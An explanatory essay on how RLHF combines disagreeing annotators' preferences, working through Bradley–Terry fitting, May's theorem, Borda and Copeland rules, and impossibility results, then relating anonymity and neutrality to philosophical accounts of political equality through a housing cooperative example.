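# Anonymity, neutrality and Pareto as expressions of political equality in the aggregation of human feedback

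## How disagreeing annotators are turned into one reward, and what an axiom is

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the company adjusts its model to fit many of these marks. Annotators often disagree, so the training has to combine their judgments. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision, compares rules for doing this using axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should meet. Under anonymity, it makes no difference who holds which preference. Under neutrality, it makes no difference which option is which, and under Pareto, a unanimous preference prevails. These conditions look much like political equality, the ideal that people count as equals in decisions that bind them, but they cover only how the collected judgments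 are combined. A developer could meet all of them with a pool of annotators that leaves out most of the people affected.

Suppose someone describes a business plan to a chatbot and asks whether it will work. The chatbot could give a candid answer, which says the plan will probably fail and explains why, or a cautious one, which lists points on both sides and suggests talking to an accountant. Ten annotators compare the two answers. Six prefer the candid one and four prefer the cautious one, but the developer has only one model to train.

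### From ten comparisons to one trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the standard version. The developer starts with a set of prompts and a language model that already writes fluent text. For each prompt, the developer gathers several candidate responses, typically written by the model itself, and annotators say which of two they prefer. If annotators rank a longer list instead, developers often break the ranking into pairs. A comparison is a record that an annotator preferred one response to another on a given prompt.

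The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the comparisons. The chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the probabilities.

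Fitting means choosing the rewards under which the recorded comparisons would have been most probable. In practice the developer minimises a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. For the ten annotators, writing d for the candid answer's lead, the sum is

6 · log(1 + e^(−d)) + 4 · log(1 + e^d).

The sum is smallest where the predicted share equals the actual share, σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(6/4), or about 0.41. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) states that, for a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds in the vote, and that a unanimous vote has no best-fitting gap. If all ten annotators agree, the sum keeps falling as d grows, so something else, such as a penalty on large rewards, has to keep d finite.

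Last, the developer trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal result, which Halpern and colleagues give in closed form, the trained model produces response y with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β·r(y)). Here β measures how strongly training favors high rewards over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the trained model gives the candid answer 60 percent of the time, which happens to match the vote. With β = 5, it does so 88 percent of the time. With β = 10, the figure is 98 percent, so the model almost never gives the cautious answer that four in ten annotators preferred.

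### Why this is more than estimation

On one reading, none of this is political. If one of the two answers really is better and annotators perceive this imperfectly, then four of them made a mistake, the reward is an estimate of the true quality, and more annotators would make that estimate more precise. Maximum-likelihood fitting suits that situation well, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have worked on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

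In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) deny that the first reading describes alignment in general, because people can differ legitimately over values and priorities. Perhaps the four annotators prefer the cautious answer because they think a machine should not discourage people. In that case they have not misperceived anything, and a thousand more annotators from the same population would leave the split near 60 to 40. The computation and its result, 0.41, are the same on both readings. If there is a true answer to recover, the only question is how accurately the method recovers it. On the second reading, the number is used to settle a conflict between people, and one can ask whether it does so fairly.

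*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the mechanism as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity. In the paper's example, the maker of a chatbot that helps school students with college admissions asks its customers which content they find useful. The customers all report their preferences accurately, but most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant lose information that may determine whether they can go to college.

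Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it has the same problem, because the reward is still implicit and the method does not address whose preferences count.

### Profiles, rules and axioms

If training combines preferences, the vocabulary of voting applies to it. A profile is the complete list of who prefers what, and an aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a collective choice, a ranking or a set of probabilities. In the ten-annotator case, each annotator can hold one of two preferences, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible profiles. If a rule can return "candid", "cautious" or "tie" for each profile, there are 3^1024 possible rules, a number with 489 digits. Most of these rules are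 absurd. For example, some always return the seventh annotator's preference, and others choose the candid answer whenever an odd number of annotators support it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the second type as an example of what axioms should exclude.

An axiom is a condition on the whole aggregation rule, and most axioms restrict how the outcome can change from one profile to another. Four axioms matter most here.

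- Anonymity: exchanging the preferences of any two people leaves the outcome unchanged, so if one of the six and one of the four swap opinions, the result at six to four must stay as it was.
- Neutrality: renaming the options in everyone's preferences renames the outcome in the same way, so if six annotators had preferred the cautious answer and four the candid one, the cautious answer would have to do exactly as well as the candid answer does now.
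- Monotonicity: more support for an option never harms it, so if the candid answer wins with six supporters it must still win with seven.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective outcome does too, so if all ten annotators prefer the candid answer, the rule may not put the cautious one first or level with it.

Grossi introduces anonymity and neutrality as roughly inspired by an idea of democratic voting, and he says that no axiom is beyond question. By May's theorem, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies a handful of such conditions when there are only two options.

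Axioms concern the rule, so we can't check them by looking at one result. If six of ten annotators prefer the candid answer, it wins under majority rule, but it also wins if the developer obeys a single annotator who is one of the six. We can tell these two rules apart only by asking which answer would have won if the same preferences had belonged to different people.

By this test the Bradley–Terry fit does well in the small case. If k of the ten annotators prefer the candid answer, its lead is ln(k/(10 − k)). That quantity depends on how many annotators are on each side and not on which ones, it changes sign when the two answers trade places, and it rises with every added supporter. So for two responses with a free reward each, and one comparison from each annotator, the fitted model ranks the responses as a majority vote would. (If some annotators supply more comparisons than others, they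 also weigh more in the sum.)

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out to identify where aggregating human feedback differs from an election. Voters rank candidates who are all on the ballot, but a reward model has to score responses that no annotator ever saw. Halpern and colleagues add that it must also extend to new prompts and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. No developer has a full profile, only scattered comparisons by a pool of annotators. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that most people with a stake in the result are not in that pool, though they too may have views on which labels to use and how to collect them. The formal results that follow set these differences aside and assume that the annotators' preferences over a fixed list of responses are fully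 known.

### Three or more responses: the Borda score

Suppose the developer adds a third response to the business question, a refusal to comment, and the annotators' preferences between the original two stay the same. The six who like candour rank the answers candid, cautious, refusal. The other four, who dislike bluntness even more than a refusal, rank them cautious, refusal, candid.

| Response | Prefer it to candid | Prefer it to cautious | Prefer it to refusal | Average share | Fitted reward |
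|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Cautious | 4 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The rewards in the last column come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all thirty comparisons, with the refusal's reward fixed at zero. The cautious answer now scores highest, although six of the ten annotators still put the candid one first. Under the fitted model, about 42 percent of annotators prefer the candid answer to the cautious one, when in fact 60 percent do.

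A response's Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers that response to a randomly drawn candidate response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. They assume that each response's reward can be set independently of the others, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random.

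The reason is short. At the best fit, a tiny change in any one reward must leave the sum unimproved. When r(y) rises slightly, the sum changes at a rate proportional to the average, over randomly drawn rivals z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the predicted share for y minus its actual share. Setting this to zero for each response gives the first-order condition

average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

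The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response (a response drawn against itself counts as half a win on both sides, which doesn't affect the ranking). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. In the table, the fitted model gives the cautious answer a 58 percent share against the candid one and 82 percent against the refusal, while the true shares are 40 and 100 percent. Both pairs of shares average 70 percent, and the fit only has to match that average.

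Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the same fitting method to rate players in tournaments. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) applies the method to elections by treating the ballots as a tournament among the candidates. It acknowledges that this violates one of the model's assumptions, because comparisons taken from one voter's ranking are not independent of each other. Nor are the comparisons independent when a developer splits an annotator's ranking into pairs.

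An and colleagues warn against confusing how the fit treats a single pair with how it treats a larger set of responses. On a single pair it follows the majority, as it did at six to four. On a larger set it follows the Borda score, which can go against the majority on any given pair. Whether that is a defect is disputed. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score rewards broad acceptability, since it tends to favour a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a response that a narrower majority backs. They also report the classic complaint that it favours bland responses. In the table it put the four annotators' preferred answer ahead because the developer happened to add a refusal to the list.

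The theorem also depends heavily on the rewards being free to vary independently. Real reward models compute every reward from shared parameters, and Ge and colleagues show that even Pareto can fail for simple models of this kind.

### Taking the majority label first

Many developers collect several opinions on each pair, keep the majority's verdict as the label and discard the rest as noise, instead of fitting the raw comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that this step changes the aggregation rule. Every share in the table becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average share is the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking responses by the number of these contests they win is a different voting method, the Copeland rule. The candid answer wins two contests, the cautious answer one and the refusal none, so the candid answer now ranks first, even though the ten annotators' preferences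 have not changed.

Majority labelling also erases the size of the minority, so a six-to-four vote and a ten-to-nothing vote produce identical data. Because a unanimous label has no best-fitting reward gap, the size of the candid answer's lead depends on the penalty for large rewards and no longer on the vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues include such a penalty in their theorem, so the ranking by contests won still holds.

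The fit also counts contests won when the developer collects only one label per pair, because every observed share is again 1 or 0. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF performs so well if it violates majority principles. They answer that under mild assumptions it satisfies them, including the principle that a response which beats every other by majority should come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the assumption as a single evaluator per comparison. But if the developer draws that evaluator at random from the ten annotators, the cautious answer wins the original pair four times in ten.

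## May's theorem and what its conditions determine

When ten annotators each compare the same two responses, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them as a majority vote would. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The ranking from the fit meets all four, so it must agree with the majority.

### The four conditions and the proof

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considers n people and two options, x and y. Person i reports Dᵢ, which is 1 if they prefer x, −1 if they prefer y and 0 if they are indifferent. A rule f takes the profile (D₁, …, Dₙ) and returns 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. Let N(1) and N(−1) be the numbers of people who report 1 and −1. Simple majority rule returns 1 when N(1) is larger, −1 when N(−1) is larger and 0 when they are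 equal. May places four conditions on f.

- Decisiveness: f returns exactly one of the values 1, 0 and −1 for every profile.
- Anonymity: f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(D_π(1), …, D_π(n)) for every rearrangement π of the people.
- Neutrality: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if f returns 0 or 1, and then one person's report rises while all others stay the same, f returns 1 for the new profile.

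Decisiveness is a weaker condition than its name suggests, because a tie counts as a result. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (Li, 2022), a computer-checked proof, omits the condition because every mathematical function meets it.

May's theorem is that a rule meets all four conditions if and only if it is simple majority rule. It is easy to show that simple majority rule meets them. Rearranging the people leaves N(1) and N(−1) unchanged, and reversing every report swaps them. Raising one report adds at least 1 to N(1) − N(−1), which turns a tie into a lead for x and preserves any lead x already had.

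For the other direction, take any rule f that meets the conditions. Because f is anonymous, its outcome depends only on how many people report 1, 0 and −1.

1. Suppose N(1) = N(−1). Reversing every report produces a profile with the same three numbers, so f must return the same value v as before. By neutrality it must also return −v. Only v = 0 satisfies both, so f returns a tie.
2. Suppose x leads by m people. Change m of its supporters to indifference. The profile is now balanced, so f returns 0 by step 1. Then restore the m original reports one at a time. The first restoration raises a report at a tie, so f returns 1. Each later one raises a report while x is winning, so f still returns 1 when the original profile is back.
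3. Suppose y leads. Reverse every report, and x leads, so f returns 1 by step 2. By neutrality, f returns −1 for the original profile.

The same argument works with five annotators. Suppose three prefer the candid answer (x), the fourth prefers the cautious one (y) and the fifth is indifferent, so the profile is (1, 1, 1, −1, 0). Changing the second and third to indifference gives (1, 0, 0, −1, 0). Its reversal, (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0), is the same profile with the first and fourth annotators exchanged. Anonymity requires the same outcome for both profiles and neutrality requires opposite outcomes, so the outcome must be a tie. Restoring the second annotator's preference gives (1, 1, 0, −1, 0), where the candid answer must win, and it must still win when the third annotator's preference is restored.

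The case of five people shows how many rules each condition eliminates. Five people can report in 3^5 = 243 ways, so there are 3^243 possible rules, a number with 116 digits. Under anonymity only the three totals matter, and five people can produce 21 combinations of totals, which leaves 3^21 rules, or about 10.5 billion. Neutrality requires a tie in the three balanced combinations. The other 18 form nine mirror-image pairs, and under neutrality the result for one combination in a pair determines the result for the other, so 3^9 = 19,683 rules remain. Positive responsiveness eliminates all but one of these.

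The proof uses profiles in which some people are indifferent, but annotators who have to pick a response can't report indifference. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) uses a version that doesn't need such profiles. It requires only that a winning or tied option become the sole winner when one person switches from ranking it last to ranking it first. Suppose the candid answer has three supporters out of five and a rule fails to make it the sole winner. By anonymity and neutrality, the candid answer must then win or tie when it has only two supporters. But if one more annotator switches to it, it has three supporters and must win alone, which contradicts the assumption.

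### What each condition excludes

Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness are independent conditions, meaning that none of them follows from the other two. The table compares majority rule with three rules that each violate exactly one of the conditions, in a group of five people who all have a preference.

| Rule | 0 for x | 1 for x | 2 for x | 3 for x | 4 for x | 5 for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
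| Simple majority | y | y | y | x | x | x |
| One person has three votes | y | y | depends who | depends who | x | x |
| x needs two thirds, otherwise y | y | y | y | y | x | x |
| Either needs two thirds, otherwise a tie | y | y | tie | tie | x | x |

Suppose the first of five people has three votes and the others have one each. Then x wins by four votes to three if the first person and one other support it, but loses by three votes to four if the other three people support it instead. This violates anonymity. The rule is still neutral, because the first person's extra votes help whichever option that person prefers, and it is positively responsive, because everyone's vote has positive weight.

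In the third row, x needs two thirds of the votes cast, and y is the default. When three voters support x, y wins. If all the voters reverse their preferences, y still wins, although neutrality requires x to win. The rule satisfies positive responsiveness because it never returns a tie and x keeps winning as its support grows.

The last rule applies the two-thirds threshold to both options and declares a tie if neither reaches it. It is anonymous and neutral, and it is weakly monotone because more support never harms an option. But it violates positive responsiveness, since the result is a tie when x has two supporters and remains a tie when x gains a third, whereas positive responsiveness would require x to win.

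*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a presentation of May's paper, also gives a rule that violates only decisiveness. The rule follows the majority but returns both 1 and −1 in a tie, so it adopts both options.

Grossi describes the rules that remain when weak monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness. If nobody is indifferent, the anonymous, neutral and monotone rules for two options are exactly the quota rules, in which an option wins alone if at least q people support it, and otherwise the two options tie. The quota q must be more than half of n, the number of people, and at most n + 1. For five people this leaves four rules, with quotas of three, four, five and six. The first is simple majority, and the last can never produce a winner. Only simple majority satisfies positive responsiveness. When n is odd, it is also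 the only quota rule that never produces a tie.

So the argument for simple majority over a rule that requires wider agreement rests largely on positive responsiveness, the condition theorists dispute most. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, reports that Campbell and Kelly saw no clear reason to impose it, and lists several attempts to replace it. One of these, by Gerhard Woeginger, requires a kind of consistency between a group and its parts. With n voters, leaving out each person in turn and applying the rule to those who remain gives n decisions. When these decisions are treated as votes, the rule must return the same outcome as it did for the original votes.

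Suppose three people report 1, 1 and −1. A unanimity rule, which declares a tie unless everyone with a preference agrees, returns a tie for the full group. Leaving out the first or the second person also gives a tie, but leaving out the third gives x. Treated as votes, these three results are 0, 0 and 1, from which the unanimity rule chooses x. It fails the test because it returned a tie for the full group. Majority rule gives the same three results, but it chooses x both from them and for the full group. Krukowski proves that Woeginger's condition, together with anonymity, neutrality and a form of Pareto, again leaves only majority rule between two options. This shows that majority rule doesn't depend on one particular wording of responsiveness. The result is less helpful for justifying the condition, because few people have a settled moral view about groups from which each member is absent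 in turn.

### More than two options

May thought the two-option case was enough, because a group's choice from a larger set could be built from its choices between pairs. Hansen reports that Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, replied that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive, and majority choices may not be. Suppose four people rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by seven to two, b beats c by six to three, and c beats a by five to four. Gammie, in *Theory May*, another computer-checked proof, follows the economist Amartya Sen in applying May's conditions to full rankings. The result is the majority verdict on each pair, and these verdicts can form a cycle, as they do here.

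Arrow also pointed out that many rules satisfy May's conditions when there are three or more options, including plurality, which counts first places, and the Borda rule, which adds up ranks. These two rules can pick different winners. When the ten annotators also ranked a refusal, the Borda rule put the cautious answer first, whereas plurality picks the candid one, which six of them ranked first. Both rules treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Under both, if a response is tied for first place and an annotator moves it from last to first in their ranking, it becomes the sole winner.

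Theorists have restored uniqueness in two ways, by restricting what people can report and by adding conditions. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, restrict what people can report. Each person votes for one option or abstains, and the rule returns one winner or a set of tied winners. They prove that plurality is then the only rule that accepts every combination of votes and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.

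Their central step resembles the argument for forced choices. By anonymity, only the vote totals matter. Suppose option j wins or ties for first with fewer votes than option h, and then enough of h's supporters switch to j to swap the two totals. Since j was already winning or tied and has now gained votes, it must be the sole winner. But the new totals are the old ones with the names j and h exchanged, so by neutrality h must now win or tie. This is a contradiction, so no option can win or tie for first with fewer votes than another.

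The defence is conditional. Goodin and List argue that plurality is the right way to count single votes, but not that ballots should collect only single votes. They repeat an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn in which 34 people rank three options x, y, z, 33 rank them y, z, x, and 33 rank them z, y, x. Plurality selects x, although 66 of the 100 prefer y to x and nobody puts y last. Goodin and List reply that such cases are an objection to the ballot rather than to plurality, since a rule given only first choices can't use the rest of each ranking.

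If people may approve of as many options as they like, the same conditions no longer single out one rule. Suppose one person approves of x and y, and another approves only of z. Approval voting counts one approval for each option and declares a three-way tie. A variant divides each person's single vote equally among the options they approve of, so x and y get half a vote each and z wins with one. Both rules are anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. To exclude the variant, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity so that the result must stay the same when the approvals for each option are shuffled separately among people. Moving the approval of y from the first person to the second leaves every option with one approval, but under the variant x wins instead of z. The stronger condition requires a rule to ignore which approvals came from the same person, which ordinary anonymity does not.

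Holliday and Pacuit take the other approach and add conditions for full rankings. Their theorem concerns Minimax, a rule that scores each option by its worst defeat, meaning the largest margin that any rival has over it. The margin of b over a is the number of people who prefer b to a minus the number who prefer a to b. The option with the lowest score wins. In the nine-person cycle, a loses to c by 1, c loses to b by 3 and b loses to a by 5, so a wins. An option that beats every other by majority always wins under Minimax.

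They keep anonymity, neutrality and their weaker form of positive responsiveness, and add two main conditions. Under positive involvement, a winning option still wins when a person who ranks it first joins. Under near immunity to spoilers, if a was the sole winner before b was added, a beats b head to head, and b doesn't win, then a must still be among the winners. The Borda rule violates this second condition in the ten-annotator case, where the candid answer beats the refusal by six to four but loses first place once the refusal is added.

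Holliday and Pacuit introduce two more technical conditions, about adding copies of the ballots or a balanced set of new ones, and prove that any rule for three options that meets all the conditions must choose from the Minimax winners. If several options have equally small worst defeats, the conditions don't determine which of them wins, but such ties become rare as the number of people grows. Positive responsiveness is necessary here too, because a rule that always declares all options tied meets every other condition. Holliday and Pacuit note that different sets of axioms single out other rules, including Borda and plurality, and leave open which set is preferable.

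### Why ratings let more rules in

Even with only two options, May's conditions no longer single out majority rule if annotators give ratings instead of just saying which option they prefer. Suppose five annotators rate each answer from 0 to 10. The candid answer gets 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the cautious answer gets 5 from everyone. The candid answer wins by 26 to 25 if we add the ratings. The cautious answer wins by about 11.2 to 10.6 if we add their square roots, and by three to two if we count how many annotators rate each answer higher.

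All three rules are anonymous and neutral. The first two also satisfy a natural version of positive responsiveness, since raising any rating of a tied answer makes that answer win. The same holds for any rule that applies a strictly increasing function to every rating and then adds up the results. There are therefore infinitely many such rules, and they differ in how much a strong preference counts against several mild ones. This difference doesn't arise in May's setting, where someone who cares a great deal and someone who barely cares both report 1. To recover majority rule from ratings, one has to add and defend a condition that only the order of each person's ratings matters.

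### When a single winner is impossible

The rules in May's theorem can return a tie, but many decisions need one winner, and then anonymity and neutrality can conflict. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives the smallest case, in which one person prefers x and another prefers y. Suppose a rule selects x. If both people reverse their preferences, neutrality requires y to win. But the new profile is the old one with the two people exchanged, so anonymity requires x to win. The same contradiction follows if the rule selects y. The first step of May's proof uses the same argument to show that an even split must produce a tie, which is not allowed here.

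Hervé Moulin found the general condition under which no rule that always selects a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral when n people each rank m options without ties. As Xia reports it, this happens exactly when m is a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1, where a divisor may appear more than once. For two options, the condition holds exactly when n is even. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) states the same general condition and gives a new proof.

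An example with ten people and seven options shows where the divisors come from. Seven is 2 + 5, and both numbers divide ten. Suppose two of the options are on one circle and the other five are on a second. Starting from any ranking, we can repeatedly replace every option with the next one on its circle, and the original ranking returns after ten steps. Suppose each of the ten people holds a different one of these ten rankings. Moving every option one place along its circle then changes who holds which ballot but leaves the collection of ballots the same. If the rule selected some option before the move, neutrality requires it to select the next option on that circle afterward, while anonymity requires it to select the same one as before. These are different options, so the rule cannot meet both requirements.

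Moulin has a second, stricter condition for rules that must also satisfy Pareto, which here means that the winner is never an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Such a rule exists if and only if no whole number from 2 to m divides n, as Bubboloni and Gori (2015) prove in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*.

| People | Options | Anonymous, neutral, one winner | The same with Pareto |
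|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 3 | Possible | Possible |
| 9 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 3 | Possible | Impossible |

The last row shows why the two conditions need to be distinguished. The divisors of 10 greater than 1 are 2, 5 and 10, and no sum of these equals 3, so an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner exists. But suppose five annotators rank the answers candid, cautious, refusal and the other five rank them cautious, candid, refusal. The candid and cautious answers are in symmetrical positions, so the rule can't select either and has to select the refusal, which all ten annotators ranked last.

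Real procedures give up one of the conditions. Bubboloni and Gori describe two common ways to break ties, which are to follow a fixed order of the options, violating neutrality, or to let a designated person's preference decide, violating anonymity. They also show that if a committee has a president, and anonymity needs to hold only among the other members, then a neutral rule that satisfies Pareto and always selects one winner exists for any number of members and options. Xia instead keeps everyone's status equal in principle and looks for rules that violate anonymity or neutrality only at profiles where every single-winner rule must. Such rules always exist for the usual kinds of ballots.

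Rules that return probabilities avoid the conflict. If five annotators prefer each answer, the rule can give each answer a probability of one half. Exchanging the annotators or the answers doesn't change these probabilities, so both conditions hold. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, treats a coin flip as arbitrary outside data, like alphabetical order, because nothing in the profile favours the option that wins. However, alphabetical order favours the same option every time, whereas a fair coin gives both the same chance beforehand.

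Allowing probabilities, however, again leaves too many possible rules. When annotators favor the candid answer six to four, majority rule with a coin flip for ties gives it a probability of 1. Random ballot, which follows the preference of one annotator drawn by lot, gives it 0.6. Both rules are anonymous and neutral, and under both an extra supporter never lowers an option's chance, but only under random ballot does an extra supporter always raise it. A trained language model also returns probabilities. In the two-answer case with equal starting probabilities, these came close to those of either rule, depending on β, the strength of the training.

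### What a defence of majority rule still needs

May proved that, for two options and reports of 1, 0 or −1, a rule meets the four conditions if and only if it is majority rule. Anyone who uses this result to defend majority rule also has to show that the rule for the decision at hand ought to meet the conditions. Xia notes that social choice theorists widely call anonymity and neutrality "minimal demands" and "uncontroversial". But wide acceptance doesn't by itself justify these two conditions, and positive responsiveness isn't widely accepted.

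Because May's theorem is an equivalence, it can also be used to argue against one or more of its conditions. The college-admissions chatbot's mostly well-off customers wanted it to mention a grant for poor students less often. Someone who is sure that the majority shouldn't decide this can accept the theorem and infer that at least one condition is not morally required in this case. They may also object to things the conditions don't cover, such as the choice of customers or a form of report that hides how much the grant matters to those who need it.

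Goodin and List also limit their claim to ordinary elections, where nothing justifies treating voters or options differently. They allow that expert panels, juries and referendums with a bias towards the status quo may need weaker conditions. They also document the theorem's importance to democratic theorists. The political scientist Robert Dahl counted it among four justifications for majority rule, and the philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Christiano made it central to their accounts of political equality. The political scientist William Riker thought he had to answer it before he could argue against populist democracy. Goodin and List also cite Riker's point that when the public chooses between only two options, an undemocratic process has often removed the others. When annotators compare two chatbot responses, the model itself has typically generated both.

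## What political equality asks for, and the argument that the axioms express it

The usual argument for requiring a rule to meet May's conditions is that they treat people as equals. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), a technical paper on voting rules that use chance, introduces anonymity as a mild fairness condition that treats all voters equally, and neutrality as a similar condition for the options. Whether these descriptions are right depends on what it means to treat people as equals, and philosophers disagree about that.

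Suppose a housing cooperative has 100 members, 20 of whom live on the ground floor, where the walls are damp. The members vote on whether to spend this year's budget on drainage or on a roof terrace. Each member has one vote and the majority decides. But the chair never calls on ground-floor members at meetings, nobody answers their letters, and most people upstairs don't know how bad the damp is. Drainage loses 80 to 20. If the upstairs members had listened, 35 of them would have changed their minds, and drainage would have won 55 to 45. The voting rule is the same in both cases, and it meets all of May's conditions.

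### Equal votes and equal power

The narrowest account of political equality concerns only the vote. Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), made voting equality one of five criteria for a democratic process. Every citizen must have an equal opportunity to express a choice at the time of decision, and each choice must carry the same weight. The cooperative meets this criterion but fails at least one of the other four, which requires equal opportunities to speak before the vote, so Dahl would not have counted it as fully democratic.

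Jonathan Still's 1981 article *Political Equality and Election Systems* distinguishes six criteria for an equal vote, ordered from weakest to strictest. The first requires that everyone have the same number of votes, the second that each vote have an equal share in electing representatives, and the third that everyone have the same probability of casting the deciding vote. The fourth is anonymity, the fifth is majority rule, and the sixth is the proportional representation of groups.

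Bartholdi et al. (2021) use an example to show that anonymity requires more than an equal chance of deciding the outcome. Nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the majority of representatives decides. If everyone else votes at random, each voter has a one in four chance of deciding the outcome, because the other two voters in the county must disagree with each other, and so must the other two representatives. Suppose option x has two supporters in each of the first two counties and none in the third. It wins, although five of the nine voters oppose it. If one of its supporters exchanges votes with someone in the third county, it loses. So the rule isn't anonymous, even though no voter has a special role in it.

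Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defines political equality as equal influence over the group's decisions, or an equal chance of it. He means the definition to suit both those who think democracy consists of counting votes and those who think it consists of public discussion, as long as everyone has equal access to the discussion, and the ground-floor members do not have equal access.

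In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin separated two kinds of political power, impact and influence. A person's impact is the difference they make through their own vote. Their influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to vote as they do. The ground-floor members have as much impact as anyone else but almost no influence. Man-kong Li's *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* sets out Dworkin's argument and objects to it.

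Dworkin thought that equality required neither equal impact nor equal influence. If only impact mattered, rich people could fairly use money to get their way as long as they cast one vote each. If influence had to be equal, the state would have to restrict how much of their own fair share of resources people spend on politics, which is unfair to those who want politics to be a large part of their lives. In Dworkin's view, a just distribution of resources already gives citizens equal respect. He defended the equal vote because history has made it a symbol of everyone's equal standing, and he thought equality would not require it in a society where it had no such meaning. He also thought that districts could justly be drawn to give voters in poorer areas more impact.

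Li replies that if the symbol has no moral force, the movements that fought for the vote had no sound moral case, and if it has some, there must be a further reason why. Some symbols need no reason beyond custom. People wear black at funerals to show respect, and red would do equally well if everyone adopted it. But a different distribution of votes would lead to different laws, which the state would enforce, so citizens can ask for a better justification than custom. This is a good objection to a purely symbolic defence because it shows that the distribution of votes needs a substantive justification, but showing that only equal votes could have one takes further argument.

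### Interests, fair terms and being heard

Other accounts start from people's interests. Equal consideration of interests requires that the same gain or loss count the same, no matter whose it is. Equal votes don't guarantee this, because damp walls may matter far more to the people who live with them than a terrace matters to anyone. Saunders cites a proposal by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey to give people power in proportion to their stake in the decision. With two votes each, the ground-floor members would still lose 80 to 40. With five votes each, they would win 100 to 80, even if nobody upstairs learned about the damp.

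But a decision can serve someone's interests and still wrong them. Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, imagines a father who books a skiing holiday because he correctly judges that his teenage daughter will enjoy it. She can still complain that he should have asked her. Marmor concludes that an authority's legitimacy depends on fair procedure as well as sound decisions. He also argues that different principles of equality apply when a group deliberates and when it decides. The cooperative could then meet the standard for deciding without meeting the one for deliberating.

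Charles Beitz, in *Political Equality* (1989), asked what terms of participation every citizen could reasonably accept. He thought these terms must protect three interests: recognition as an equal, fair treatment of one's needs, and conditions for informed public deliberation. He did not think they had to equalise power. For example, he wanted to guarantee every candidate enough campaign money rather than cap what the richest may spend. The ground-floor members could reasonably reject the cooperative's terms, because a vote without a hearing does not protect their interest in informed deliberation, and probably does not protect their interest in fair treatment of their needs either.

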